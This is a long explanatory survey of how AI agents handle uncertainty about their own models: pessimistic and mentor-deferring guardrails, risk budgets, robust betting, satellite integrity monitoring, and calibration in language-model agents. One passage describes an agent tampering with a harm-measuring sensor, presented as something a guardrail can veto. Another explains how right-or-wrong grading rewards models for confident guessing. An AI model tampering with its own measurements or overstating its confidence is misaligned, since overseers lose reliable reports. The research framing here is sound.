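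Bengio and colleagues tested both guardrails on a simulated bandit with ten arms. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards, and a reward above a set threshold made the bandit explode, killing the agent. There are 1,024 such lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.005%. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averages the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this test, the proof therefore covers only values of α that make the agent safe but nearly useless.

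Even a guardrail that knew the true theory, and therefore the exact risk of each action, let many agents die when it allowed a 10% risk of death per action. An agent taking that risk on each of 25 actions would have a 93% chance of dying.

The method could also discourage tampering. One theory may define harm by what really happens, and another by what a sensor records. They make the same predictions while the sensor works, so data from that period cannot eliminate just one of them, and with a small enough α the guardrail very probably keeps both. If the first theory counts interfering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can veto even the first attempt to tamper. The argument has the same structure as the one about the gloomy twin.

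### Asking an advisor about traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studies traps, states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. Suppose one action gives a point of reward per step and the other leads permanently to a state that never gives any. If the agent doesn't know which is which, no learning method can avoid the trap in both possible worlds. An agent that explores at random will eventually enter every trap it encounters.

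In Kosoy's solution, an advisor occasionally acts for the agent. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least some minimum probability of taking a best long-term action. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, one of which must be true. It periodically draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

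Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy proves how fast the agent learns. If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the total loss compared with the best policy grows 1,000-fold, so the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth. The number of delegations grows only about tenfold. But the result covers only a much narrower setting, with finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer must fix the horizon in advance.

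The agent permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, which could create false certainty if it discards the true one. With N hypotheses that start out equally likely, Ville's inequality limits the chance of this to about ηN, or 1% for 100 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.01%. Kosoy's bound on the loss includes a term of the same size. The limit on this risk applies only if the true hypothesis is one of the N.

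### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism relaxes the assumption that the agent has a complete and correct model. Each hypothesis may specify only some features of the world, and the agent assumes the worst about the rest. "The chance of heads is between 40% and 60% on every toss" is such a hypothesis, and it is true of a fair coin. In an example from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), the hypotheses leave more open, predicting something about one recommended action in each situation and nothing about the others. The truth must still fit one of the hypotheses.

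Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how such an agent updates. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds their expected value to the score of each remaining possibility instead of simply discarding those outcomes, so that its later choices agree with its original plan.

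This resolves the painted-coin problem, in which a maximin agent would give up points to avoid seeing which side of a coin faced up. Let p be the probability of the statement X, anywhere from 20% to 70%. Once the agent sees "X", accepting the bet contributes 9p − 4 points and its plan to accept after "not X" contributes 5 − 9p, for a total of 1 point whatever the value of p. Refusing leaves 5 − 9p, which can be as low as −1.3. The agent therefore accepts, as planned, and has no reason to avoid the information.

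Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind and tested it on two-armed bandits. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher chance of a reward also carried some chance of a 1,000-point loss. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to whether its world was risky. The table compares it with ordinary Bayesian agents that always took the arm with the best expected payoff.

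| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution prevented most of the damage from a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds the cautious agent's median loss was 99 times as high. The test is also weak evidence about unforeseen dangers, because the agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world. The program handles only small problems in which actions don't change the agent's situation, and its losses still grow in proportion to time.

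In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) prove that faster learning is possible in one such setting, where rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Their method runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Its total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds lead to roughly ten times the loss. They measure that loss against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is a lower standard than the best result possible in the actual world.

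Several small extensions of this setting are NP-hard, so a fast general method for them probably doesn't exist. A simpler version of the algorithm shows that pessimism alone isn't enough for learning. It assumes the worst about what a hypothesis leaves open, but it explores by choosing the arm whose worst case could still turn out to be the best. This way of exploring is reasonable in a bandit, where a bad choice wastes one round, but it could be fatal in a world with traps the agent can't escape.

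### Computation, mentors and paralysis

Nobody can run Cohen and Hutter's agent with a rich collection of models. Even their approximate algorithm goes through every possible history up to its planning horizon. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before and the agent tolerates an error of 0.01, that horizon is 459 steps. With two possible actions, two observations and two rewards at each step, there are about 10^414 histories. Practical versions would need approximations, and the proofs don't cover the errors these introduce. Bengio and colleagues also worry that the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit errors in an approximate risk estimate.

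The safety guarantee also depends on the mentor's behaviour, because once the mentor causes a disaster, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it. However, the mentor doesn't have to recognize dangerous plans, which is an advantage over systems in which a person watches and intervenes. People may reliably avoid causing a complicated disaster themselves yet be unable to spot an unfamiliar sequence of actions that leads to it.

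The result that queries become rare does not establish how many there will be. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, for example, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would never stop asking.

Paralysis is harder to avoid because the gloomy twins that make the agent safe also exist for harmless events. A β high enough to stop a robot from causing its first explosion also stops it from opening a particular door for the first time, if the door's twin has at least as much weight as the explosion's. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

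They argue informally that a very pessimistic agent could still outperform people. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern it is more than 99% sure is real, and they suspect people often miss such patterns. But a pattern in past observations cannot refute a twin whose event has never happened. Only the event itself can, and it does so immediately, because the twin predicts zero reward and the agent receives more. The mentor can therefore free the robot to use the door by opening it once, but this makes the agent's freedom depend on how many harmless new things the mentor has tried.

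## Risk budgets that shrink as uncertainty grows

If an agent refused every action that could conceivably end in disaster, it would hardly act at all, so engineers usually allow it some risk up to a total limit, called its risk budget. When the agent is unsure which of its models is right, it should do less with the same budget.

### Dividing a limit on failure

A chance constraint requires the probability of failure to stay below a set limit. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner that takes such limits as instructions. In one example, a small automated aircraft carries a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic area. The passenger accepts a 1% chance of missing the stops or their time limits, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a no-fly zone or a storm.

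Planners more often assign a large penalty to a crash, but a penalty doesn't cap the probability of one. If a crash loses 1,000 points, the planner will accept a 5% chance of crashing whenever the safe detour loses more than 50 points.

The limit applies to the whole plan, which can fail at many moments. Planners usually handle this with Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one failure is no higher than the sum of the separate probabilities. A robot with a budget of 1% for 20 steps can therefore allow 0.05% at each. The inequality holds however the failures are related, but it can greatly overstate the risk. If a single bad position estimate would cause all 20 failures at once, the true total is 0.05%. The quadcopter planner of Fisac and colleagues understated the risk because it counted only the riskiest moment of a path.

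Equal shares also waste the budget. Suppose the robot's position error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and it must pass close to a wall at two of the 20 steps. With an equal share of 0.05% per step, it must stay 33 centimetres from the wall. If it instead allows 0.49% at those two steps and 0.001% at each of the others, the total is still just under 1%, but it can pass within 26 centimetres. At the other steps it must stay 43 centimetres away, which doesn't restrict it in open space.

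Ono and colleagues choose the shares of the risk budget and the path together. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) reports a simpler improvement. To avoid a box-shaped obstacle, a robot has to be clear of only one of its sides, so the planner can allocate none of the budget to the others.

### When models disagree about the risk

All these calculations rely on a model of the risk. Suppose an action fails 0.1% of the time under an optimistic model that holds 90% of the weight, and 5% of the time under a pessimistic model that holds 10%. The average is

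0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

Averaged across the models, the action's failure rate is within the 1% budget, but under the pessimistic model it is 5%. A rule that uses the average would permit the action until the pessimistic model's weight rose above 18%.

If the weights are right, the average is the correct probability for a single attempt, but it is less informative for a fleet. If 1,000 robots each take the action once, the average predicts about six failures, while one model predicts 1 and the other predicts 50. A designer who can tolerate six failures may not be able to tolerate a one-in-ten chance of 50.

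A stricter agent keeps its risk within budget under every model in its set. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) applies this rule to path planning. The probability of a collision over the whole journey must stay within the budget under every distribution in the set, and the planner uses Boole's inequality to divide that budget among the obstacles and time steps.

Applying the risk limit under the most pessimistic model makes the budget shrink as uncertainty grows. If the pessimistic model always puts the risk 50 times higher than the optimistic one does, a 1% limit under the pessimistic model leaves only 0.02% under the optimistic one. Once evidence eliminates the pessimistic model, the full 1% becomes available again. As with maximin, however, one far-fetched model in the set can rule out every useful action.

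### Counting how bad the failures are

A chance constraint doesn't account for how severe a failure is. A robot with a 1% chance of getting scratched and a robot with a 1% chance of falling down a stairwell both meet a 1% limit.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst share θ of cases. If a failure has probability q and costs L, and success costs nothing, then for any θ of at least q

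CVaR = (q/θ) × L

For q = 1% and θ = 5%, CVaR is a fifth of the loss. If the scratch loses 10 points and the fall loses 1,000, their CVaRs are 2 and 200. With θ at 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as θ approaches zero it approaches the worst possible loss. The formula also shows that CVaR is the expected loss an agent would calculate if it inflated the failure probability from q to q/θ, here from 1% to 20%.

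An agent can apply the same idea to its models by averaging the risk over the most pessimistic 20% of the weight, instead of averaging over all the models or taking the highest risk. In the example above, half of that share predicts a 5% risk and half predicts 0.1%, so the average is 2.55% and the action exceeds the 1% budget. A far-fetched model with a weight of one in a million would hardly change the result.

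### Sizing a bet

Some decisions are about how much to risk. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly proposed in 1956, picks the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and so its long-run growth rate. For a bet at even money with a win rate p, a stake of a fraction f gives

growth per bet = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

When an agent makes repeated even-money bets with win probability p, its long-run growth rate is highest if it stakes a fraction f = 2p − 1 of its wealth on each bet. At a win rate of 55%, the agent should therefore stake 10% of its wealth, which then grows by about 0.5% per bet over the long run.

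Now suppose the 55% is an average of two equally likely models, 50% and 60%. The Kelly stake for the next bet is still 10%, because the formula is linear in p. If the 50% model is right and the agent keeps staking 10%, its wealth shrinks by about 0.5% per bet. After 1,000 bets it would typically have less than 1% of its money left, whereas at a true rate of 55% it would have about 150 times what it started with.

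Sun and Boyd (2018), in *Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling*, choose the stake with the highest worst-case growth over a set of distributions. If that set includes a 50% win rate on an even-money bet, any stake above zero has negative worst-case growth, so the agent bets nothing. If it sees results only when it bets, it will never discover a win rate above 50%. Staking 1% of its bankroll would let it keep learning, and would reduce long-run growth by only about 0.005% per bet if the win rate is really 50%.

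Between a full stake and none, there is a good case for erring low. For small edges, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) approximates the growth rate as

growth ≈ 2aδ − a²/2

where a is the stake and δ is the true edge, the win rate minus 50%. Half the best stake gives three quarters of the best growth, but twice the best stake gives none. An agent that believes in a 60% win rate when the truth is 55% therefore stakes 20% and gets nowhere. Even unbiased estimates are costly if they are noisy. By the same paper's formula, a bettor whose estimate of the edge has a standard error as large as the edge itself gets only about 24% of the best growth, even if it never bets when the estimate is negative.

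### Tying caution to entropy

Under the rules so far, a designer decides how wide the set of models should be. In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) set the width from the agent's belief. Their framework, RATTL (Risk-Adversarial Total-Reward Learning), is for an agent in an environment with a hidden type, such as a driver who may be careful or aggressive. The agent has a list of possible types and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

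For each action, the agent averages the types' forecasts of what happens next. It then considers every forecast within a certain distance of that average and values the action by the worst of them. The distance is

radius = β × entropy of the belief

where β is a sensitivity that the designer chooses and the entropy is in natural logarithms. With two types and β = 1, the radius is 0.693 at even odds, 0.056 at 99% confidence and zero at certainty.

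RATTL uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one forecast into another. Moving 10% of the probability to an outcome two units away gives a distance of 0.2. The designer therefore has to specify how far apart the outcomes are.

Ganguly and Křetínský prove lower and upper bounds on the agent's value for its situation. The lower bound is the value it would calculate if the radius stayed at its maximum. The upper bound is the average, weighted by its belief in each type, of what it could earn if it knew the type from the start. Once the evidence has identified the true type, the radius is zero and the agent plans as if it had known the type all along. The proofs assume that the types are distinguishable and that the agent always has some minimum chance of finishing within a fixed number of steps. Convergence also requires the agent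 to keep visiting situations where it can tell the types apart.

In a follow-up, *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) calculated these values for a five-state corridor where a hidden storm might make the agent slip. The gap between the agent's value and the upper bound was 8.4 points when the agent thought a storm and calm weather equally likely, 4.4 when it was 95% sure of calm weather, and zero when it was certain.

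When there are only two outcomes, the method is equivalent to CVaR. If the average forecast gives a catastrophe probability q and the outcomes are a distance D apart, the worst forecast within the radius raises that probability to q + radius/D, as long as this stays below 1. CVaR raises it to q/θ, so the two match when

θ = q / (q + radius/D)

The table shows the result for q = 1%, D = 1 and β = 1.

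| Confidence in the leading type | Worst-case chance of catastrophe | Equivalent CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | Worst 1.4% of cases |
| 99% | 6.6% | Worst 15% of cases |
| 99.9% | 1.8% | Worst 56% of cases |

With three or more outcomes, the exact match with CVaR disappears, because the worst forecast depends on the distances between them.

### Catastrophes with zero probability

The choice of distance measure matters most for a disaster that the average forecast rules out. Ganguly and Křetínský compared three measures, each with a radius of 0.25, on a five-state example in which falling off a cliff has a probability of zero and the expected value is 57.5.

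| Distance measure | Worst-case value | Probability moved to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | −345 | 40% |
| Total variation | −217.5 | 25% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | −3.4 | 0% |

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite for any forecast that gives probability to something the original rules out, so no finite radius includes a forecast in which the fall can happen. The robust-control rule of Hansen and Sargent also leaves out such forecasts, because it penalizes changes by the same divergence. In the follow-up, Ganguly and Křetínský raised the loss in such a disaster from 50 to 1,000. A risk measure based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence did not change, while the Wasserstein one rose by 807.5.

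The gap between −345 and −3.4 exaggerates how much better one measure is in general, because a radius of 0.25 means something different for each. The more important difference is whether a measure allows the fall a positive probability when the model gives it zero. Total variation does so too. The Kullback-Leibler divergence can include the fall only if its probability has a floor above zero. With a floor of 1%, a radius of 0.25 allows that probability to rise to about 14%. None of the three measures accounts for a disaster that is missing from the list of outcomes.

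### The bridge

Ganguly and Křetínský illustrate RATTL with an agent at a bridge that may be safe or dangerous. If the agent sprints, it loses 1 point, then either reaches the goal and gains 100 if the bridge is safe, or falls and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous. If it crawls, it loses 20 points but reaches the goal either way. The goal and the fall are one unit apart, and β is 1.

If α is the agent's probability that the bridge is safe and H is the entropy of its belief, the two actions are worth

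sprint = −1,001 + 1,100 × max(0, α − H)

crawl = 80 − 1,100 × H

The agent crawls until α reaches 1,081/1,100, or 98.3%, and then sprints. An agent that ignored ambiguity and maximized its expected payoff would switch at the same point, so the switch isn't evidence of caution that fades as the agent learns. The payoff-maximizing agent values sprinting at −1,001 + 1,100α and crawling at 80, which are equal when α is 98.3%.

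| Probability that the bridge is safe | Sprint, RATTL | Crawl, RATTL | Sprint, plain average | Crawl, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1,001 | −682 | −451 | 80 |
| 85% | −531 | −385 | −66 | 80 |
| 99% | 26 | 18 | 88 | 80 |
| 99.9% | 89 | 71 | 98 | 80 |

At 99%, for example, sprinting is ahead by 8 points with or without the penalty. RATTL subtracts the same 1,100 × H from both actions, which lowers the agent's expected reward but doesn't change which action it chooses. Ganguly and Křetínský note that the switch doesn't depend on β in this example, which they attribute to the example's symmetry.

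The symmetry is hard to justify here, because crawling is safe under both types. At even odds, RATTL values it at −682, although every model the agent has predicts 80. If crawling is exempt from the penalty, the switch comes where

α − H = 1,081/1,100

which gives a probability of about 99.8%. An agent that starts at even odds and receives reports that favour a safe bridge by 4 to 1 would then sprint after five such reports in a row instead of three. The sensitivity β now matters too, since halving it moves the switch to 99.6%.

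A designer could build in this exemption by scaling each action's radius to how much the types disagree about it, which is completely for sprinting and not at all for crawling. Crawling may still fail in a way that neither type describes, but penalizing every action equally for that possibility can't help the agent choose between them.

Building the set from the models has the same effect as the exemption. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) does this for an uncrewed surveillance aircraft that doesn't know how the threats around it behave. The aircraft starts with a list of possible behaviours, plans for the worst of them and drops each one that its observations make implausible. In simulations, it earned more reward and was detected less often than planners that trusted a single model or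 never narrowed the list. At the bridge, such an agent would crawl, which is worth 80, until it dropped the "dangerous" type, and then sprint. With a cut-off of 1%, it would start sprinting at 99% confidence, however large the possible loss.

### When the doubt disappears too early

RATTL's caution depends on the agent's belief, so it fails when the agent is wrongly confident. Suppose the agent at the bridge hears one 4-to-1 report that the bridge is safe and mistakenly counts it ten times. The correct probability is 80%, and sprinting would lose 121 points on average. But the agent is 99.9999% sure the bridge is safe, its radius is about 0.00001, and it values sprinting at almost 99 points. The exemption for crawling doesn't help, because the penalty on sprinting is also close to zero.

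The bounds on value don't protect the agent either, since they compare its own calculations with one another. Ganguly and Křetínský point out that the true forecast usually lies outside the feared set until the agent has identified the type. When the agent is 98.3% confident that the bridge is safe, the radius covers probabilities of falling up to 8.7 percentage points above its average forecast. If the bridge is actually dangerous, sprinting is certain to end in a fall, which is 98.3 points above that forecast. Ganguly and Křetínský describe the bounds as a statement about value, not a guarantee of behaviour, and they have tested RATTL only on small calculated examples.

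Sets that shrink by other rules have the same weakness. Choi and Li's guarantee holds only while the true behaviour is still on the list. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses a credible interval, a range that contains most of the posterior probability. The interval shrinks to the true value if the estimate converges to it, but if the model is misspecified, the interval can shrink just as fast around a wrong value.

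A floor under each type's probability keeps the radius above zero, but its height can permanently determine how the agent behaves. In the original bridge example, the agent switches from crawling to sprinting at 98.3% confidence. A floor of 2% caps its confidence at 98%, so it will always crawl, however much evidence it gathers. A floor of 1% lets it reach 99% and sprint. If crawling is exempt from the penalty, however, even a floor of 1% rules out sprinting, and only a floor below about 0.2% allows it. A designer therefore needs to consider the payoffs when choosing the floor.

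Entropy doesn't reveal misspecification either. The fair-coin agent is nearly certain of a wrong model most of the time, so its radius would be close to zero. Widening the radius when misfit is high would help in such cases.

### A fixed budget for satellite faults

Aviation engineers have worked out a detailed risk budget for satellite navigation. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) lets an aircraft's receiver check its own position. *Implementation of the Reference Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (She, Misovec and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposed successor, Advanced RAIM, that combines several satellite constellations, such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. The figures below come from the reference algorithm of an EU-US working group, the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019).

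For an approach that relies on satellite guidance down to 200 feet above the runway, the budget is 10⁻⁷. In at most one approach in ten million may the position be wrong by more than 35 metres vertically or 40 metres horizontally without a warning. The algorithm reserves 98% of this budget for vertical errors. The receiver then works through four steps:

1. It lists the possible faults, from a single bad satellite to a whole constellation, with probabilities that ground stations supply. It can leave out rare combinations if their total probability is below 8 × 10⁻⁸, but it charges that total to the budget in full.
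2. It calculates the position from all the satellites, and again for each listed fault without the satellites that the fault would affect.
3. It compares the positions. If any of them differs too much from the all-satellite position, the receiver withdraws the service unless it can find a consistent set of satellites.
4. If they agree, it calculates a protection level, a distance large enough that the risks from all the faults add up to no more than the budget. The approach can go ahead only if the vertical protection level is below 35 metres.

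A listed fault's share of the risk is its probability multiplied by an upper bound on the chance that it causes an error beyond the protection level and still passes the comparison.

The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup gives an example with ten satellites in two constellations. Each satellite has a fault probability of 10⁻⁵ and each constellation 10⁻⁴, which makes 12 faults to monitor. The vertical protection level is 18.3 metres, well within the limit. Putting the example's figures into the formula shows that about half of the vertical budget covers a fault in one constellation, an eighth covers a fault in the other, and a third covers combinations of faults that the receiver doesn't monitor. Faults in single satellites use almost none of the budget, because the receiver can easily detect them using the other nine satellites.

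The risk budget stays fixed, but the aircraft may fly fewer kinds of approach as uncertainty grows. The protection level rises when fewer satellites are in view. If the vertical protection level reached 40 metres, the aircraft could no longer fly this approach, but it could still fly a less demanding one with a limit of 50 metres.

The comparison of positions serves as a disagreement flag, and the algorithm sets the flag's threshold from a separate budget for false alarms. The algorithm also has a recommended misfit check, which tests whether the satellites' signals fit together overall. If that check fails while all the positions agree, the fault is probably a kind that isn't on the list, and the receiver treats the protection level as invalid.

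Unlike RATTL, the receiver doesn't take more risk as it gathers reassuring evidence. Agreement between the positions limits how large an undetected error is likely to be, but it never lowers the probability that the receiver assigns to a fault. This caution also makes the receiver reject some approaches that would have been safe.

The weak point is the list of fault probabilities. She and colleagues report that six groups programmed the algorithm independently and compared the results in pairs. They rated 14 of the 15 comparisons good and one fair. This is strong evidence that the programs are correct, but it doesn't test the probabilities that go into them. If whole-constellation faults were ten times as common as the example assumes, the algorithm's bound on the risk from those two faults alone would be more than six times the entire vertical budget, but the receiver would still report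 18.3 metres.

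## Language-model agents that carry beliefs from step to step

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly gives a language model the task, the steps taken so far and their results, then carries out the action the model writes. The agent's beliefs are in that growing text and in the numbers the network computes while processing it. Unlike a satellite receiver, which keeps its fault probabilities in a table, the agent usually has no table of probabilities that its designers can inspect. Nothing in this setup applies Bayes' rule or keeps uncertainty above a minimum.

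### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of a crash and is 70% confident that a database ran out of memory. It writes "the database ran out of memory." At the next step, that sentence appears alongside real measurements, and nothing marks it as a guess. If a plan depends on five guesses recorded this way, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, there is only a 59% chance that all five are true.

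Once an agent writes a doubtful conclusion into its history, later steps treat the mistake as part of the environment. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Spiral of Hallucination". *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss of uncertainty when one step or agent passes its result to the next. Passing on a confidence score solves only part of the problem. An agent that receives the diagnosis "database, 70%" can't tell from this that the other 30% was a full disk, so it doesn't know what else to check.

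The text can also omit things that the network has already worked out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play games with hidden information. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a hidden fact from the network's internal numbers, and compared the probes' predictions with the models' answers to direct questions. The probes were more accurate in four of five tests. The exception was guessing a secret word, where the researchers could not use an ordinary probe. To check whether the probes were doing some of the inference themselves, they also trained the same kind of formula on the raw record of the game. This formula came close to the probe's accuracy only for the opponent's strategy, which is nearly a simple count of past moves.

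### Agents that stop making progress

In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) study agents that solve puzzles by asking questions. They measure an agent's progress by the logarithmic loss of its belief on the true answer, which falls to zero as the agent becomes certain of the truth. Their central assumption is that, beyond some level of loss, the agent's errors in updating its belief grow at least in proportion to the loss, so an agent far from the truth misreads new evidence more badly than one close to it. From this they prove that an agent can reach a point where its loss stops falling on average, however many more questions it asks. They call this a belief trap, and one visible sign is that the agent repeats questions.

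That proof depends mostly on the assumption. Zou and colleagues tested it on a puzzle task with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and errors did rise with the loss in both.

Traps also interfere with training. When reinforcement learning gives a reward only at the end, the algorithm must assign credit to individual steps. If an agent asks five good questions followed by twenty useless ones and then fails, the useless ones can lower the estimated value of the good ones until training discourages them. T3, a method proposed by Zou and colleagues, ends a training episode when the set of possible answers has barely shrunk for several steps in a row. For example, a question that cuts 1,000 possible answers to 100 is progress, but T3 would end the episode after several consecutive questions that ruled out almost none.

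The number of steps matters because any measure of progress is noisy. According to the paper's bound, if normal progress exceeds the cut-off by one standard deviation of the noise, after allowing for bias, waiting six steps keeps the chance of wrongly ending a productive run below 5%. Across five tasks, the method improved performance by up to 30 points and used up to 34% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). T3 acts only during training, so it cannot help a deployed agent that gets trapped.

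### Updating too little and too much

Sobotka and colleagues had a model play repeated rounds of one game against an opponent of one of two types, each choosing between two moves with its own fixed probabilities. Bayes' rule determines exactly how far each move should shift the log-odds between the types. The researchers compared these shifts with the actual changes in the model's beliefs over 800 games. For the beliefs they read from the network, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its starting value by the tenth round. In a poker game and a game about a hidden identity, it fell that far by the third turn.

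Random errors in the probe could lower that correlation but would not explain a systematic change in the size of the updates. Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size early on and later became too small. By round 15, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from the network's internal state, and the middle moves were the hardest.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite problem. The models they tested overreacted to new data instead of relying too heavily on their prior knowledge. Five frontier models searched seven datasets for the best protein, reaction or catalyst, choosing a batch of experiments in each round. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how probable they considered each ingredient of the best candidate. A rational agent cannot predict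 which way its next piece of evidence will move its belief, but if an agent jumps to 90% on evidence that supports only 60%, its belief will tend to fall back later. Every model showed this pattern, even when the chemical names and descriptions were removed from the prompt.

Akke and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study by He and colleagues, in which models forecasting events or reviewing academic papers drifted back towards their initial opinions as they reasoned further without new data. Akke and colleagues also found that, on the usual test, even a rational agent appears to overreact if its beliefs are measured with noise. They still found overreaction after correcting for this bias. The bias cannot explain He and colleagues' result, because it works in the opposite direction.

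Models may rely heavily on whatever is in their context, which would reconcile these findings. Without new data, the context is mostly their own earlier reasoning. When experimental results arrive, the models would rely mainly on those. The timing also fits, because beliefs in the biochemical search moved most in the first round and later updates were better calibrated. In both settings, the response to new evidence seems to weaken relative to Bayes' rule as the record grows.

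A simple mistake could produce this pattern. The robot whose "window" reports are four times as likely in the kitchen as in the workshop would make it if it used the share of "window" reports as its probability of being in the kitchen. After one such report, its probability would be 100%, when the correct figure is 80%. After seven "window" reports out of ten, it would be 70% instead of 99.6%. Another "window" report should then add 2 bits of evidence but would add only 0.2. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two studies used different models and measured beliefs differently. But if this explanation is right, a fixed tempering power would help early in a task and make the later updates even weaker.

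### What stated confidence is worth

The simplest way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask it to write down a probability, which is called verbalised confidence. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They grouped runs by the agent's stated confidence at the last step and compared each group's stated confidence with its success rate. For a standard agent, the average gap was 31 percentage points on ALFWorld and 34 on WebShop.

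The same numbers were much better at ranking runs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, final confidence scored 0.91 on ALFWorld and 0.86 on WebShop. A confidence threshold can therefore be useful even when runs with 90% confidence don't succeed 90% of the time. But by the last step, an agent may already be able to see whether it has finished the task. The lowest confidence at any step of a run separated successes from failures less well, scoring 0.67 on ALFWorld and 0.61 on WebShop.

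These results depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues found a strong link between stated confidence and correctness in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a weaker one in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' method on a Mistral model with about 7 billion parameters, and its confidence scored 0.42 and 0.40 on two sets of yes-or-no questions. Scores below 0.5 mean the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

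Semantic entropy measures how much several answers from one model disagree, instead of asking the model to state its confidence as a number. A program samples the answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Suppose ten answers to a question are all worded differently, but six mean "Canberra" and four mean "Sydney". The entropy is 3.3 bits if each wording counts as a separate answer, but 0.97 bits if the answers are grouped by meaning. If all ten answers mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero, even if they are wrong. Calculating it requires several answers to each question, but a semantic entropy probe can estimate it from the model's internal activations for a single answer.

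Shi and colleagues instead trained a reader to predict from those internal numbers whether an answer was wrong. In all three of their settings, it separated right from wrong answers better than semantic entropy, the probe and several measures based on token probabilities. The reader had an advantage over semantic entropy because it learned from 512 questions with known answers in each setting, whereas semantic entropy needs no labelled answers.

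### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute part of the problem to how developers grade models. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. A model that guesses with a 10% chance of being right will score higher than one that abstains. They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. With a penalty of

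t / (1 − t)

points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points. This is Chow's rule for when a classifier should decline to answer, applied to an exam.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much of a model's overconfidence comes from grading. A penalty also teaches a model when to answer, not what confidence to state. One way to train for that is to subtract the Brier score from the reward:

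reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, honestly stating p earns p² on average, while always claiming 100% earns 2p − 1. At p = 60%, honesty earns 0.36 and bluffing 0.2. The model also still gains from finding better answers, because p² rises with p. But because this reward uses the Brier score, it does little to discourage a model from rounding 99.9% up to 100%.

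### Keeping doubts in the agent's memory

An agent with a better belief might not act on it. Sobotka and colleagues read beliefs from the network and calculated that choosing the best move for those beliefs would have raised its payoff in about 95% of games. Writing the beliefs into the prompt changed the models' moves considerably but didn't consistently improve their results. Anyone proposing a system that stores uncertainty therefore has to show that the agent performs better with that information.

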